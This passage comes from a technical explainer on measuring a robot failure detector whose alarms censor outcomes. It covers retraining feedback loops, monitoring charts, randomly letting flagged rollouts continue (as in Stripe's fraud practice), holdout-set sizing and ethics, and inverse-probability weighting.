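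Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop with a model that predicts death, using the records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays in which roughly 10% of patients died. They assumed that doctors who trust a false alarm switch the patient to palliative care, so the patient dies and the alarm is recorded as correct. After each retraining, they reset the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 20% on the old and new data combined.

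The false-alarm rate kept climbing on test patients whose labels the model could not alter, and it climbed faster when the threshold stayed fixed. For a logistic regression model, the AUC stayed about the same. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so it depends only on how the model ranks patients and doesn't change if all the scores rise together. A company that tracks only the AUC could therefore miss the rise in false alarms.

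The false-alarm rate generally rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only part of the time. Updating on the newest data alone gave the worst results, and keeping the original training data limited the rise best. Of the several ways Adam and colleagues tried to clean the new data, dropping every case the model had flagged came closest to an ideal method that removes only the wrong labels. Dropping flagged cases is sensible for training a classifier but dangerous for setting a threshold from successes, because removing flagged rollouts from the pool makes the threshold fall.

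The nearest published counterpart to the fleet's falling threshold comes from fraud detection. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) used more than 500,000 account applications to a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. As with blocked card payments, no one learns whether a blocked application was fraudulent, and the industry commonly reuses blocked applications as examples of fraud. The researchers repeated this practice over four rounds of retraining. In each round, they set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, measured against the labels a bank would have.

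They also had the real labels, which showed that the true false-alarm rate for applicants in the older age group rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. The bank would have gone on believing it was near 5%. The derivation above gives 18.5% for a fourth calibration, but it assumes an unchanged detector and isn't specific to one group, so it needn't match the 30%. Both figures exceed 5% because honest applications that the old model blocked no longer count as honest, so they don't affect the new threshold.

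The two studies differ on whether discarding old data helps. Pombal and colleagues found that dropping older observations seemed to narrow the gap between the believed and true false-alarm rates, but it widened the gap between age groups. In the intensive-care simulation, relying on recent data was among the worst choices. Neither result necessarily applies to robots.

In a later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) write that the process can end with the model predicting its own outputs instead of the outcome that people care about.

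### Retraining on outcomes that people have changed

Takeovers and hard stops cause different kinds of feedback. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes feedback that affects which data are used for training from feedback that changes outcomes, and notes that the effects may take time to appear.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give a mathematical account of outcomes changed by intervention. Their main setting is medicine, where a score estimates each patient's risk and doctors act on it before the outcome occurs. Analysts then fit a new score, using patient information from before the doctors acted and outcomes from after, and replace the old score with it. The paper calls this naive updating.

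A higher score leads to a stronger intervention, which lowers the observed risk and therefore the next score. For a given kind of patient, the next score is h(z), where z is the current score and h is a decreasing function. Exactly one score reproduces itself, so that h(z) = z. The theorem says what happens around that point:

- If the slope of h there is −1 or steeper, the scores don't settle unless they start exactly at that point. They end up alternating between two values.
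- If interventions respond only mildly to the score, and risk responds only mildly to the interventions, the scores converge.

The proof assumes that each new score fits its data perfectly and uses only data from the latest period. It also assumes that every period brings new patients from the same population, that the underlying risks and the doctors' responses stay the same, and that everything changes smoothly.

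An invented robot example shows both patterns. Suppose 70% of loose grips fail if left alone, and an operator who steps in saves 90% of the rollouts that would have failed. If the operator steps in on a share of loose grips equal to the current score z, recalibrating gives a new score of 0.7 × (1 − 0.9z). Starting from 70%, the scores run 26%, 54%, 36% and so on, before settling at 43%. At that point the score matches how often loose grips fail when operators respond to it, but it is far below the 70% that would fail if left alone.

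If the operator instead steps in on every loose grip that scores above 50% and on no others, the scores never settle. When loose grips score 70%, the operator saves nearly all of them, and the log shows 7% failures. The next detector therefore scores them at 7%, nobody steps in, and 70% fail, so the detector after that scores them at 70% again. A sharp cut-off like this doesn't meet the theorem's smoothness conditions, but the scores alternate in the same way.

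Liley and colleagues also show that a better model can look worse. In one example without interventions, switching to a better kind of model cut the average error of the scores from 0.124 to 0.056. When doctors acted on the old score before the new model was fitted, the new model's error was 0.197. Managers who compared 0.197 with 0.124 would wrongly conclude that the new model was worse. Even when scores converge, the result may not be a good use of effort. In another example, a different score with the same intervention cost gives a slightly lower rate of bad outcomes than the converged score, 42.3% against 42.8%.

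The theorem applies to a robot fleet only where people change outcomes, because its model has no missing outcomes. Liley and colleagues list pooling data from all periods as an open problem, so their result doesn't establish whether scores will stabilize for a company that recalibrates on its old and new logs together.

### Monitoring the risk at a given score

A company that can't measure its detector's accuracy may still be able to notice when the detector gets worse. Feng and colleagues, whose work on hospital alerts came up earlier, developed a method for this that uses only data from the patients who received no extra treatment. In the fleet, these patients correspond to rollouts without an intervention.

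They track how often patients with a given score have the bad outcome, not the model's overall accuracy. Suppose a fleet has 900 low-scoring rollouts, of which 2% would fail, and 100 medium-scoring ones, of which 40% would fail. If operators step in on 20 of the medium ones, chosen without regard to how they would end, about 50 of the 980 untouched rollouts fail, or 5.1%. If the operators become more cautious and step in on 80, about 26 of the 920 untouched rollouts fail, or 2.8%. The failure rate among all untouched rollouts nearly halves although the robot and detector are the same, while the rate among the medium-scoring ones stays at 40%.

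In a simulation where doctors began to rely more on the model halfway through, a chart of the unadjusted error rate gave far too many false warnings, while a chart of risk at a given score gave them at the intended rate.

The method works if either of two conditions holds.

**Conditional exchangeability** means that among cases with the same score, the decision to intervene is unrelated to Y(0), the outcome without intervention. This holds if operators look only at the score, but fails if they also look at the camera image and step in when the block is slipping. If the log records what the operator saw, analysts can compare cases that match on both the score and that information.

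Under the assumption of **time-constant selection bias**, operators may use information that nobody records, as long as the resulting error stays the same. Suppose 40% of medium-scoring rollouts would fail, but operators stop the worst ones, so only 30% of the rollouts they leave alone fail. If the true rate later rises to 55%, the observed rate rises to 45%. Both observed rates are ten points too low, so the observed change of 15 points is still correct. Analysts need to measure changes in percentage points because the error cancels only when they subtract one rate from another.

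If the company keeps retraining its detector, it also has to keep the monitoring data separate from the training data. Otherwise the outcomes used to judge the detector will already have influenced its scores.

Feng and colleagues put the data on a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations until they become hard to explain by chance. An initial period, assumed to be free of problems, gives the expected failure probability p at each score. For every later case without an intervention, the analyst computes Y − p, where Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. In its simplest form, the chart shows

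C(t) = the largest value of |(Y_s − p_s) + … + (Y_t − p_t)| over all starting points s.

While the risks are unchanged, the differences average zero and their sum moves up and down without a trend. If failures become more common at the same scores, the differences are positive on average and the sum grows. Every starting point has to be tried because nobody knows when the change began. The full version also weights each difference by the score, so it can detect a change that affects only some scores.

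The chart gives a warning when C(t) crosses a limit. To set the limit, a computer repeatedly simulates outcomes for the scores that occurred, assuming nothing has changed, and finds how high C(t) goes by chance. Because the limit is based on the actual scores, a change in how often operators step in doesn't cause false warnings. The chart needs a long enough initial period, and with a short one it gave too many false warnings.

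Other simulations tested how quickly the chart notices a real change:

- Retraining the model after a large change delayed the typical warning by 80 cases. After a small change, it often repaired the model before the chart could react, and the chart gave a warning in fewer than half the runs.
- When doctors treated nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk and nearly no one below, the effect depended on where the change occurred. Warnings came much later if risk had risen mainly among high-risk patients, and about as soon as before if it had changed evenly at both ends.
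- When doctors changed how they used unrecorded information just as the model deteriorated, the chart's chance of noticing fell by 30%.

Feng and colleagues also replayed hospital records for a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained it on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 and counted anyone who got at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false warning. The chart started rising in May 2020, early in the pandemic, and gave a warning late that year.

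The timing is plausible, because the mix of surgical patients had changed. But the department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the analysis assumed that treatment depended only on the model's score, which the replay can't confirm. A version of the model retrained every ten patients produced no warning.

### A hard threshold leaves no evidence above it

All of this depends on observing some untreated cases at the scores where the risk changes. Statisticians call this positivity, which means that a case at any score of interest must have some chance of going without an intervention. Feng and colleagues show that the chart can limit false warnings without positivity but needs it to detect real changes.

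When a detector stops the robot at every alarm, positivity fails above the threshold because no flagged rollout runs to the end. The fleet's chart would use only the 1,845 unflagged rollouts. It could show that failures had become more common just below the threshold, but not how many of the 155 flagged rollouts would have failed. Suppose a worn gripper raised the failure rate of flagged rollouts, if they were allowed to continue, from 39% to 80% and left the others unchanged. The log and the chart would be the same. An analyst could fit a curve below the threshold and extend it upward, but no logged rollout could show whether the extended part was right.

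Feng and colleagues suggest collecting additional data to fill such gaps, for instance by withholding the model's advice from randomly chosen patients where that is ethical. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) study the same problem, which they call censored feedback, in *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*. They also propose exploring, within limits, the cases that a decision rule would hide.

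### Signs of drift in a log

The easiest check is to count how many successes in a new calibration pool scored above the old threshold. If the pool were complete and the old threshold still right, about 5% would. With 100 successes, the chance of finding none above it is less than 1%, so an engineer who finds none can conclude that the pool is probably cut off at the old threshold. With 19 successes the chance is 38%, so finding none is weak evidence. If some successes scored above the threshold, the engineer should find out who finished them, because a pool that records only "success" may include tasks that people completed.

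The counts after a recalibration help show which way the threshold moved. When the pool leaves out stopped rollouts, alarms increase and missed failures fall. The fleet would go from 155 alarms a month to at least 245. When the pool includes human rescues, alarms decrease and missed failures rise. The fleet's alarms would fall from 155 to about 108, and its missed failures would rise from 40 to about 58. Missed failures are the more dependable sign because those rollouts ran to the end. A change in the robot's work can produce either pattern, so the counts alone don't identify the cause.

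It therefore helps to keep the original calibration recordings and test every new threshold on them. If the detector is unchanged and 9.75% of the successes in those recordings exceed a new threshold meant for 5%, either the scores of current good rollouts have fallen or the calibration pool is missing its highest-scoring successes. The number of successes above the old threshold helps to tell which. If the detector has been retrained, the engineer can score the same recordings with each version. If the scores for one kind of scene rise, fall and rise again across versions, that suggests the alternation that Liley and colleagues describe.

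Adam and colleagues propose a test for the loop in which alarms become labels. It compares the share of labelled failures that the detector flagged before deployment with the share it flagged afterwards. Suppose the fleet's detector flagged 60 of 100 failures in a trial without interventions. If every alarm is then labelled a failure in the deployment log, the detector appears to have flagged 155 of 195, or 79.5%. The difference is about three and a half standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. With only ten failures in the trial, it would be less than two standard errors. The share can also rise because the robot's failures have become easier to detect, so an engineer who finds such a jump should then check how the stopped rollouts were labelled.

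## Letting a random share of flagged rollouts continue

A company can find signs of trouble in its log, but the log doesn't show how many of the 155 stopped rollouts would have failed. To learn that, the company has to let some flagged rollouts, chosen at random, run to the end.

If flagged rollouts are chosen at random to continue, they differ from the ones that stop only by chance, and an analyst can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. Leaving the choice to operators doesn't work because their selection can bias the estimate. In the earlier example, operators let 45 flagged rollouts continue because they looked safe. All 45 succeeded, so a precision calculated from them would be zero.

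### The procedure

1. Before starting, the company writes down which alarms are eligible. The rule can use only what the system knows at the moment of the alarm, such as the task, the object in the gripper and whether a person is within reach. All other alarms stop the robot as before, and the log gives them a let-through probability of zero.
2. The company sets the let-through probability, which is the known chance that an eligible flagged rollout continues. In the fleet it will be 20%, and every alarm will be eligible.
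3. When the score passes the threshold, software draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.2, the rollout continues. Otherwise the arm stops.
4. The software logs the score, the let-through probability, the number drawn and what the robot then did. It also logs the versions of the detector and the policy. It does this for the stopped rollouts too.
5. When a rollout ends, someone who hasn't seen the score records the outcome, with the same time limit and the same definition of success as for unflagged rollouts.

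The company doesn't know its detector's precision when it sets the first probability, so it should assume that every alarm could be true. If it can accept 12 failures a month and expects 155 alarms, it can set the probability to 12/155, or about 8%. Once the results suggest that roughly four in ten alarms are true, it can raise the probability to about 20% and still expect about 12 failures. If failures come faster than expected, the company can lower the probability and log the change. If it set the probability to zero, it couldn't observe the outcome of any alarm for the rest of the month.

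Operators shouldn't see the alarm on a rollout that is allowed to continue, because they may step in, and then nobody learns whether the robot would have failed. To check for this, count the rollouts that continue. With 155 alarms and a 20% chance of continuing after each, about 31 rollouts should continue, with a standard deviation of about five. If only 12 do, somebody is probably stopping the rest.

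The draw overrides only the failure detector. On every rollout, the arm's controller still enforces limits on force, speed and workspace independently of the detector. If the arm presses too hard on the tray or leaves its permitted area, the controller stops it regardless of the draw.

When the force limit stops a continued rollout, it censors the outcome just as stopping at the alarm would have. Without the stop, the arm might have cracked the tray, or the block might have slipped into place a moment later. Suppose 31 flagged rollouts continue, of which 18 succeed, 9 fail and 4 hit the force limit. Precision in this sample is 29% if all four would have succeeded and 42% if all four would have failed. Leaving them out gives 33%, but that assumes they would have failed as often as the others, and an arm probably hits its force limit more often when something has already gone wrong.

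The log therefore needs a separate ending for these rollouts, which should record which limit stopped the arm and when, and the analyst should report the range. An operator's emergency stop needs the same treatment. A company may prefer to count a hard-limit stop as a failed task, since the limits also apply in ordinary work. This is reasonable if the company decides it beforehand and applies the same rule to unflagged rollouts.

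### How Stripe did it with card payments

The most fully described precedent comes from Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Manapat explained how Stripe tests a model that scores each payment for fraud.

In his account, Stripe trained a model on payments from January to September 2013 and tested it on those from October. It didn't use November and December because cardholders can take weeks or months to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment. The test went well, so Stripe began blocking every payment that scored above 50. A year later, it trained a new model in the same way on newer payments. The new model did much worse in the test and also did badly in production.

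The large drop occurred because the old model had been blocking payments for a year, so the new data held no outcomes for the payments it had blocked. A common guess was that criminals had changed their methods, which Manapat says they do, but not enough to explain such a large drop. In the abstract of another talk with the same title, Manapat says that if a model blocks some types of fraud more than others, a new model trained on the remaining data will be biased towards the fraud that got through. The fleet's replacement detector looked bad for a similar reason.

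Stripe's basic remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. Manapat showed the calculation with a million payments.

| Score | Payments | Outcomes observed | Legitimate | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Of the 5,000 high-scoring payments that went through, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the model's precision is 80%. Stripe let through one in 20 high-scoring payments, so those 4,000 frauds represent 80,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, which brings the total to 90,000. The model caught 80,000 of them, so its recall (another name for the detection rate) is 80,000/90,000, or 0.89.

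These numbers are illustrative, and Manapat called them fake. They imply that 9% of payments are fraudulent, whereas Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000. So the 0.89 does not measure Stripe's real system.

The same log can test any number of new models or thresholds, because it holds outcomes from the whole range of scores. An ordinary live trial splits the payments between two models and compares only those two. The let-through payments can also go into the training data for the next model, where each counts 20 times.

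Manapat then describes a better rule, in which the higher a payment's score, the lower its chance of being let through. Many payments scoring just above 50 go through, fewer at 60, fewer still at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100. If the risk team has a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud it lets through on purpose, Stripe learns more by spending that budget near the threshold, where Stripe is least sure, than on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. The analyst must then weight each outcome by one divided by the probability that its payment was let through.

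Under this rule, the precision and recall that Stripe calculated over the previous 90 days sometimes jumped sharply. A payment that had a one in 10,000 chance of going through counted as 10,000 payments, so a single such payment entering or leaving the 90-day window could shift the result.

A robot fleet would run into this problem much sooner because it has so few alarms. Suppose 15 of the fleet's 155 monthly alarms had very high scores and the company let 1% of those rollouts continue. One would continue about every seven months, and it would have to represent 100 flagged rollouts. A fleet of this size should either use one probability for all eligible alarms or lower it only slightly as the score rises, for instance from 25% near the threshold to 10% at the top.

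### What it costs the fleet

If the company lets a random 20% of flagged rollouts continue, it sees the outcome of about 31 of the 155 rollouts flagged each month. About 12 of those fail and 19 succeed. Stopping the arm would have prevented the 12 failures, so letting these rollouts continue raises the fleet's failures from 40 a month to about 52, compared with 100 without a detector.

The estimated precision is 12/31, or 38.7%. The 95% margin is approximately 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the precision and n is the number of flagged rollouts observed. With 31 rollouts, the margin is about 17 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 56%. Between 33 and 87 of the month's alarms would then be true. Given the 40 missed failures, the detection rate would be between about 46% and 68%. Based on the log alone, it could have been anywhere from 0 to 79.5%.

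| Margin on precision | Flagged rollouts observed | Failures accepted | Months at a 20% let-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 31 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 points | 91 | 35 | 3 |
| 5 points | 365 | 141 | 12 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many observed rollouts. A higher let-through probability reaches the same margin sooner, but with just as many failures. At 50%, the company would reach a margin of 5 points in less than five months and would still accept about 141 failures. The policy or the work may change during the year the slower trial takes, so its result is an average over that year.

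Checking a more precise detector means letting more rollouts fail. If 80% of its alarms were true, estimating its precision to within 5 percentage points would take only 246 observed rollouts, but 197 of them would fail.

The trial allows 12 failures but also avoids 31 stops. Suppose a stop takes two minutes to reset and a failure takes ten minutes to clean up. The failures then take 120 minutes and the avoided stops save 62, so the trial adds about an hour of work a month. If a failure took only five minutes to clean up, the trial would add no work, and the company would have reason to ask whether the detector should stop the robot at all.

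That possibility is realistic. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that, for a simulated robot, even an idealised detector could have a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% before unnecessary resets outweighed the benefit of ending failures early. The fleet's detector has a rate of 5%. The limit depends on how often the policy fails and the resources a reset takes, so it doesn't transfer directly to the fleet, and a failure that breaks a camera would change the calculation completely.

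### One draw per rollout

A detector can raise several alarms during one rollout. For example, the score rises when the block slips, falls when the gripper tightens, and rises again when the block slips again. If the software independently gives the rollout a 20% chance of continuing at each alarm, a rollout with two alarms has a 4% chance of running to the end, and one with three has a 0.8% chance.

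This also distorts the sample, because rollouts that are going wrong are likely to raise more alarms. Suppose each of the fleet's 60 true alarms would be followed by two more if the robot continued, and none of the 95 false alarms would be followed by another. In an average month the company would observe 19 successes and about 0.5 failures, and a simple count would give a precision of about 2.5%. An analyst could correct this by counting each rollout with three alarms 125 times, but the company would observe only about six such rollouts a year.

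The software should make one random draw per rollout, at the first alarm, and apply the result until the rollout ends. If the rollout may continue, the software logs later alarms but doesn't act on them. Each flagged rollout then has the same 20% chance of reaching its end. Even a single slip may keep a detector that scores two frames a second above its threshold for ten seconds, and a new draw on each of those frames would stop almost every such rollout.

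The one exception is when a later alarm falls outside the eligibility rule, for instance because a person has come within reach since the first alarm. The robot should then stop, and the log should record the ending the same way as a hard-limit stop.

A robot arm may stop, reset and reach again for the same badly placed block. The second attempt is a new rollout with its own draw, but the two outcomes are probably related. An analyst who treats them as independent will report too narrow a margin of error. Making one draw for all the attempts at the same block avoids this, though it leaves fewer independent cases. Stripe had a similar problem with criminals who try a card ten times in a row. Manapat recommends a single decision for the whole payment session, so that either every attempt goes through or none does, because the statistics assume independent events.

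### Other ways to see the outcome

Instead of deciding at random after each alarm whether to let the rollout continue, the company could choose 20% of all rollouts before they start and keep the detector silent on them, so that it computes its scores but can't stop the arm. It could also keep the detector silent on every rollout for a trial period.

| Design | Flagged rollouts observed per month | Failures accepted per month | Time to observe 365 |
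|---|---|---|---|
| 20% draw at the alarm | 31 | 12 | 12 months |
| Detector silent on 20% of rollouts | 31 | 12 | 12 months |
| Detector silent on all rollouts | 155 | 60 | 10 weeks |

Silencing the detector on a random share of whole rollouts lets the same share of flagged rollouts continue, on average, as deciding at random at each alarm, and it avoids the problem of repeated alarms. The company can also suspend other interventions on those rollouts, such as an operator stepping in without an alarm, which it can't do with a draw at the alarm. But it has to choose the rollouts before it knows anything about them. With a draw at the alarm, it can exclude from the draw any alarm that goes off while the arm is holding something fragile.

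An analysis of the silent design should still use the other 1,600 rollouts. The 400 silent rollouts would contain about 20 failures, 12 of them flagged, which gives a detection rate of 60% with a margin of error of about 21 points. The company also sees every missed failure among the 1,600, and including those narrows the margin to roughly that of the draw at the alarm.

A silent trial is the quickest option, and before launch it causes no extra failures because alarms aren't stopping the robot yet. Its weakness is again that the policy or the work may change afterwards. A company could run a silent trial before launch and then let a small random share of flagged rollouts continue, perhaps 5%, to check whether the trial's result still holds. In the fleet, that would add about eight observed rollouts a month, of which three would fail.

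Another option is to delay the stop. After an alarm, the robot continues until the last moment when stopping would still prevent damage, and some rollouts will recover or finish before then. This requires knowing how late the robot can stop. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) measured this for an arm that carries an object on a flat plate at the highest speed its joints allow. The task fails if the object falls off.

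The researchers replayed a failed rollout with an emergency stop halfway to the moment of the fall. If the object stayed on, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one. Repeating this narrowed down the last moment when a stop could still prevent the fall. In simulation, a computer ran the replays. On the physical arm, the researchers repeated the movement and pressed the emergency stop at different times, so they observed this deadline directly.

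They use the deadline to judge whether an alarm comes early enough to help, but it also shows how much room there is for delay. Several versions of an earlier detector they tested raised an alarm on every rollout, successful or not, when 8% to 30% of the movement was complete. If each alarm had stopped the arm immediately, the log would contain no finished rollouts.

A delayed stop accepts few extra failures, but it doesn't replace the random draw. Rollouts still unresolved at the deadline get cut short, and those are probably the ones most likely to fail. The observed outcomes would then include too many successes, which would make the detector look too pessimistic. The deadline also differs between rollouts, and Shangguan and colleagues found it by replaying past failures. A live system would have to estimate it and leave a margin. It may be best to combine the delay with the draw, so that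 we learn a little more from the rollouts that must stop.

### How large a holdout set should be

Liley and colleagues suggested a related method for medical risk scores, a holdout set of randomly chosen patients for whom nobody calculates the score. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the score, so the patients' outcomes can safely be used to train the next version, but the patients lose any benefit the score brings.

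Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large the group should be. For a population of N patients and a holdout set of n, the total cost is

cost(n) = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost of a patient treated without the score, and k₂(n) is the average cost of a patient treated with a score trained on n held-out patients. A larger holdout set improves the score, so k₂ falls as n grows, but each extra patient helps less than the one before. If the set is very small, many patients are treated with a poor score, and if it is very large, too many are treated without one. Under fairly general conditions, there is one best size in between.

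Suppose k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the loss with a perfect score and a measures how quickly the score improves with data. The total loss is lowest at n = √(aN / (k₁ − c)). The best holdout size grows with the square root of the population N, so quadrupling the population doubles the holdout set and halves its share of the population.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They considered about 400,000 pregnancies over five years and looked for the holdout size that would minimize the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases. Their first estimate was 10,271 pregnancies, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about the shape of k₂, gave 13,313. That is almost a third larger, but the expected number of cases is nearly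 the same (8,172 against 8,164). The researchers had no access to the original patient data, so they used synthetic data designed to resemble it to estimate how the score improves.

They advise choosing a larger size when in doubt, because the cost rises at most in proportion to n above the best size but can rise much faster below it. They also advise planning the updates before a score goes into use. For a robot fleet, that means building the random draw into the software before the first alarm stops an arm.

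Their formula balances the loss from holding people out against the benefit of a better score, so a larger population justifies a larger holdout set. The fleet's table instead shows the margin of error, and measuring precision to within 5 points takes about 365 flagged rollouts whether the fleet has 50 arms or 5,000. A company with few arms therefore has to let a much larger share of its flagged rollouts continue, or accept a wider margin.

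A robot fleet also has an advantage over a hospital in that only flagged rollouts need a holdout, because an unflagged rollout proceeds exactly as it would without a detector. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against replacing a holdout set with patients who were scored but went untreated, because the score may have influenced the decision not to treat them. If robot operators can see the scores and sometimes step in below the threshold, unflagged rollouts need a holdout too.

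### When a failure is unacceptable

The obvious objection is that the company would be letting a robot fail after its own detector had raised an alarm. The company would have chosen to risk any expensive part that the failure broke, and a better estimate of the detector's precision would not justify injuring someone.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare two medical scores to show that the ethics of a holdout set depend heavily on what happens to the people held out. SPARRA, a Scottish score, estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors consider it along with much other information, so a patient without a score probably suffers little harm, and none of it immediately. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for sepsis, which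 can kill quickly. Chislett and colleagues argue that withholding its alerts would be a "gross violation" of research ethics even if the patients consented. The formula from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also rules out a holdout set in such a case, because k₁ is infinite if not even one case may go without the score.

Both papers also point out that going without a holdout set can harm people, because an inaccurate score affects everyone it guides. Chislett and colleagues expect this harm to be greatest where withholding the score is also most dangerous. In a robot fleet, a detector that has lost half its sensitivity without anyone noticing lets through failures that nobody chose to allow. This is a reason to measure the detector somehow, but it doesn't justify letting a rollout continue when the arm is swinging towards a person.

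A company might also reply that it is only running some rollouts the way it did before the robot had a detector. That is a fair point unless the company took on more fragile objects or faster movements because it had the detector.

The case for a randomised trial is strongest when nobody knows whether stopping the robot helps. Doctors accept such trials only when experts are uncertain which treatment is better, and the same uncertainty exists for a robot detector that might be stopping more good rollouts than bad ones. Chislett and colleagues note that this condition doesn't hold for a score that has already proved useful.

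In practice a company can confine the failures to places where they do little damage, though each way of doing so leaves something unmeasured.

An operator can limit the trial to low-stakes tasks, such as moving a sponge, which someone can pick up if the arm drops it. But the detector's precision may be different on glass jars, which are heavier and more slippery, and which the policy may handle differently. Applying the sponge result to jars assumes that precision is similar for both. No flagged jar rollouts were allowed to continue, so the log has no data to check this.

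The company can move the trial to a padded cell, or build a duplicate cell with dummy objects and no people nearby. Failures there do little damage, so the company can let every flagged rollout continue and reach 365 quickly. The detector still has to raise the same alarms there as in the real cell. Padding can stop a dropped object from rolling away, so the robot recovers more often than it would on a hard bench. With no people nearby, the company can't measure how often someone walking past the camera causes a false alarm.

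Silencing the detector in one randomly chosen working cell resembles what Chislett and colleagues call cluster sampling, in which whole hospitals or districts join the holdout set together. Everyone in the cell works under the same rule, and the company can take extra precautions there. But if that cell has the oldest arm or the easiest work, its results won't represent the fleet. Asking shift teams to volunteer their cells has a similar weakness, because the teams that volunteer may be the ones whose robots seldom fail.

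The company can sort alarms into severity tiers by the worst plausible result of letting the rollout continue. It might continue half the flagged rollouts where an object could end up in the wrong place, a tenth where something could break, and none where a person is within reach. This concentrates the observations where failures do the least harm and avoids adding risk to people, but the company can't measure precision in the top tier because all of those rollouts are stopped.

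Suppose 30 of the fleet's 155 alarms fall in that top tier, and the company learns without error that 45 of the other 125 are true, a precision of 36%. For all 155, precision could be anywhere from 29% to 48%, and the detection rate from 53% to 65%. Both ranges are much narrower than before the trial, but all the remaining uncertainty is about the alarms that matter most. Restoring the moment of the alarm in a simulator and running it forward can give some evidence about them without risk to anyone, but the company then has to trust the simulator.

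Rare damage is also hard to measure among the flagged rollouts that are eligible to continue. If 31 of them continue and none breaks a camera, the true share that would break one could still be as high as 9%. A month without an accident is therefore weak evidence that letting flagged rollouts continue is safe, and it is not enough reason for a company to raise the probability of letting them continue.

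## Estimating accuracy from logged decisions

After a month of letting 20% of flagged rollouts continue, the fleet's log has outcomes for 31 of them, 12 failures and 19 successes. The other 124 stopped at the alarm. Because the 31 were chosen at random, they can represent all 155 flagged rollouts. Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each observed outcome by one divided by the probability of observing it, so at 20% each outcome counts five times.

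### Weighting the outcomes

For each flagged rollout, let p be its let-through probability. R is 1 if the rollout continued and 0 if the arm stopped. Y is 1 if the rollout would fail if left alone and 0 if it would succeed. Summing over all flagged rollouts gives

- estimated true alarms = sum of R × Y / p
- estimated false alarms = sum of R × (1 − Y) / p

A stopped rollout has R = 0, so its unknown Y drops out of both estimates. The log already contains the missed failures and the unflagged successes, so these two estimates are enough to calculate the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and precision.

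The two sums are unbiased, meaning that their average over many repetitions of the draw is the correct number. For true alarms, the proof takes two lines:

- For one rollout, R is 1 with probability p whatever Y is, so the average of R × Y / p is p × Y / p = Y.
- The average of the whole sum is therefore the sum of all the Ys, which is the number of true alarms.

The proof holds only if p is correct. If the software logs 20% but operators quietly stop half of the rollouts that should continue, the true chance is 10% and the estimate is about half what it should be. p must also be above zero, since p / p is otherwise undefined. The three rates have a small bias because they are ratios of estimates, but it shrinks as outcomes accumulate.

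The fleet had an estimated 12 × 5 = 60 true alarms and 19 × 5 = 95 false ones. The detection rate is 60 / (60 + 40) = 60%, the false-alarm rate is 95 / (95 + 1,805) = 5%, and precision is 60 / (60 + 95) = 38.7%.

These estimates match the hidden truth exactly because the example uses an average draw. A different draw would have let other rollouts through, and that variation alone gives the detection rate a 95% range of roughly 48% to 68%. The margin on precision is 1.96 × √(0.387 × 0.613 / 31 × 0.8), or about 15 points, so between 36 and 84 of the 155 alarms would be true. The formula includes the factor 0.8 because the company has seen a fifth of the month's alarms and is unsure only about the rest. The earlier range of 46% to 68% left this factor out.

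A company that wants to predict future months needs a wider range, because the number of failures also varies. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) gives an interval formula for the equivalent medical problem. Applied to the fleet, the formula gives a range of about 46% to 74%.

### Unequal probabilities

Now suppose the company lets 25% of flagged rollouts continue when the score is near the threshold, and 10% when it is far above. The weights are then 4 and 10. In this version, 32 of the 115 alarms near the threshold are true and 28 of the 40 high-scoring ones are, which again makes 60. One month's draw might look like this:

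| Score | Alarms | Weight | Failures seen | Successes seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 115 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Far above it | 40 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

A simple count gives a precision of 12/34, or 35%, which is too low because it underrepresents high-scoring rollouts. Weighting gives 8 × 4 + 4 × 10 = 72 true alarms and 20 × 4 + 2 × 10 = 100 false ones. The total is 172 alarms rather than the 155 the company knows there were, mainly because six high-scoring rollouts happened to continue instead of the expected four.

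**Normalised weights** correct for this by scaling the estimates so they add up to the known total. Multiplying by 155/172 gives 65 true alarms and a detection rate of 62%, compared with 64% from the raw weights. The company can also scale each row separately, since it knows how many alarms were in each. That gives 115 × 8/28 + 40 × 4/6, or about 60 true alarms.

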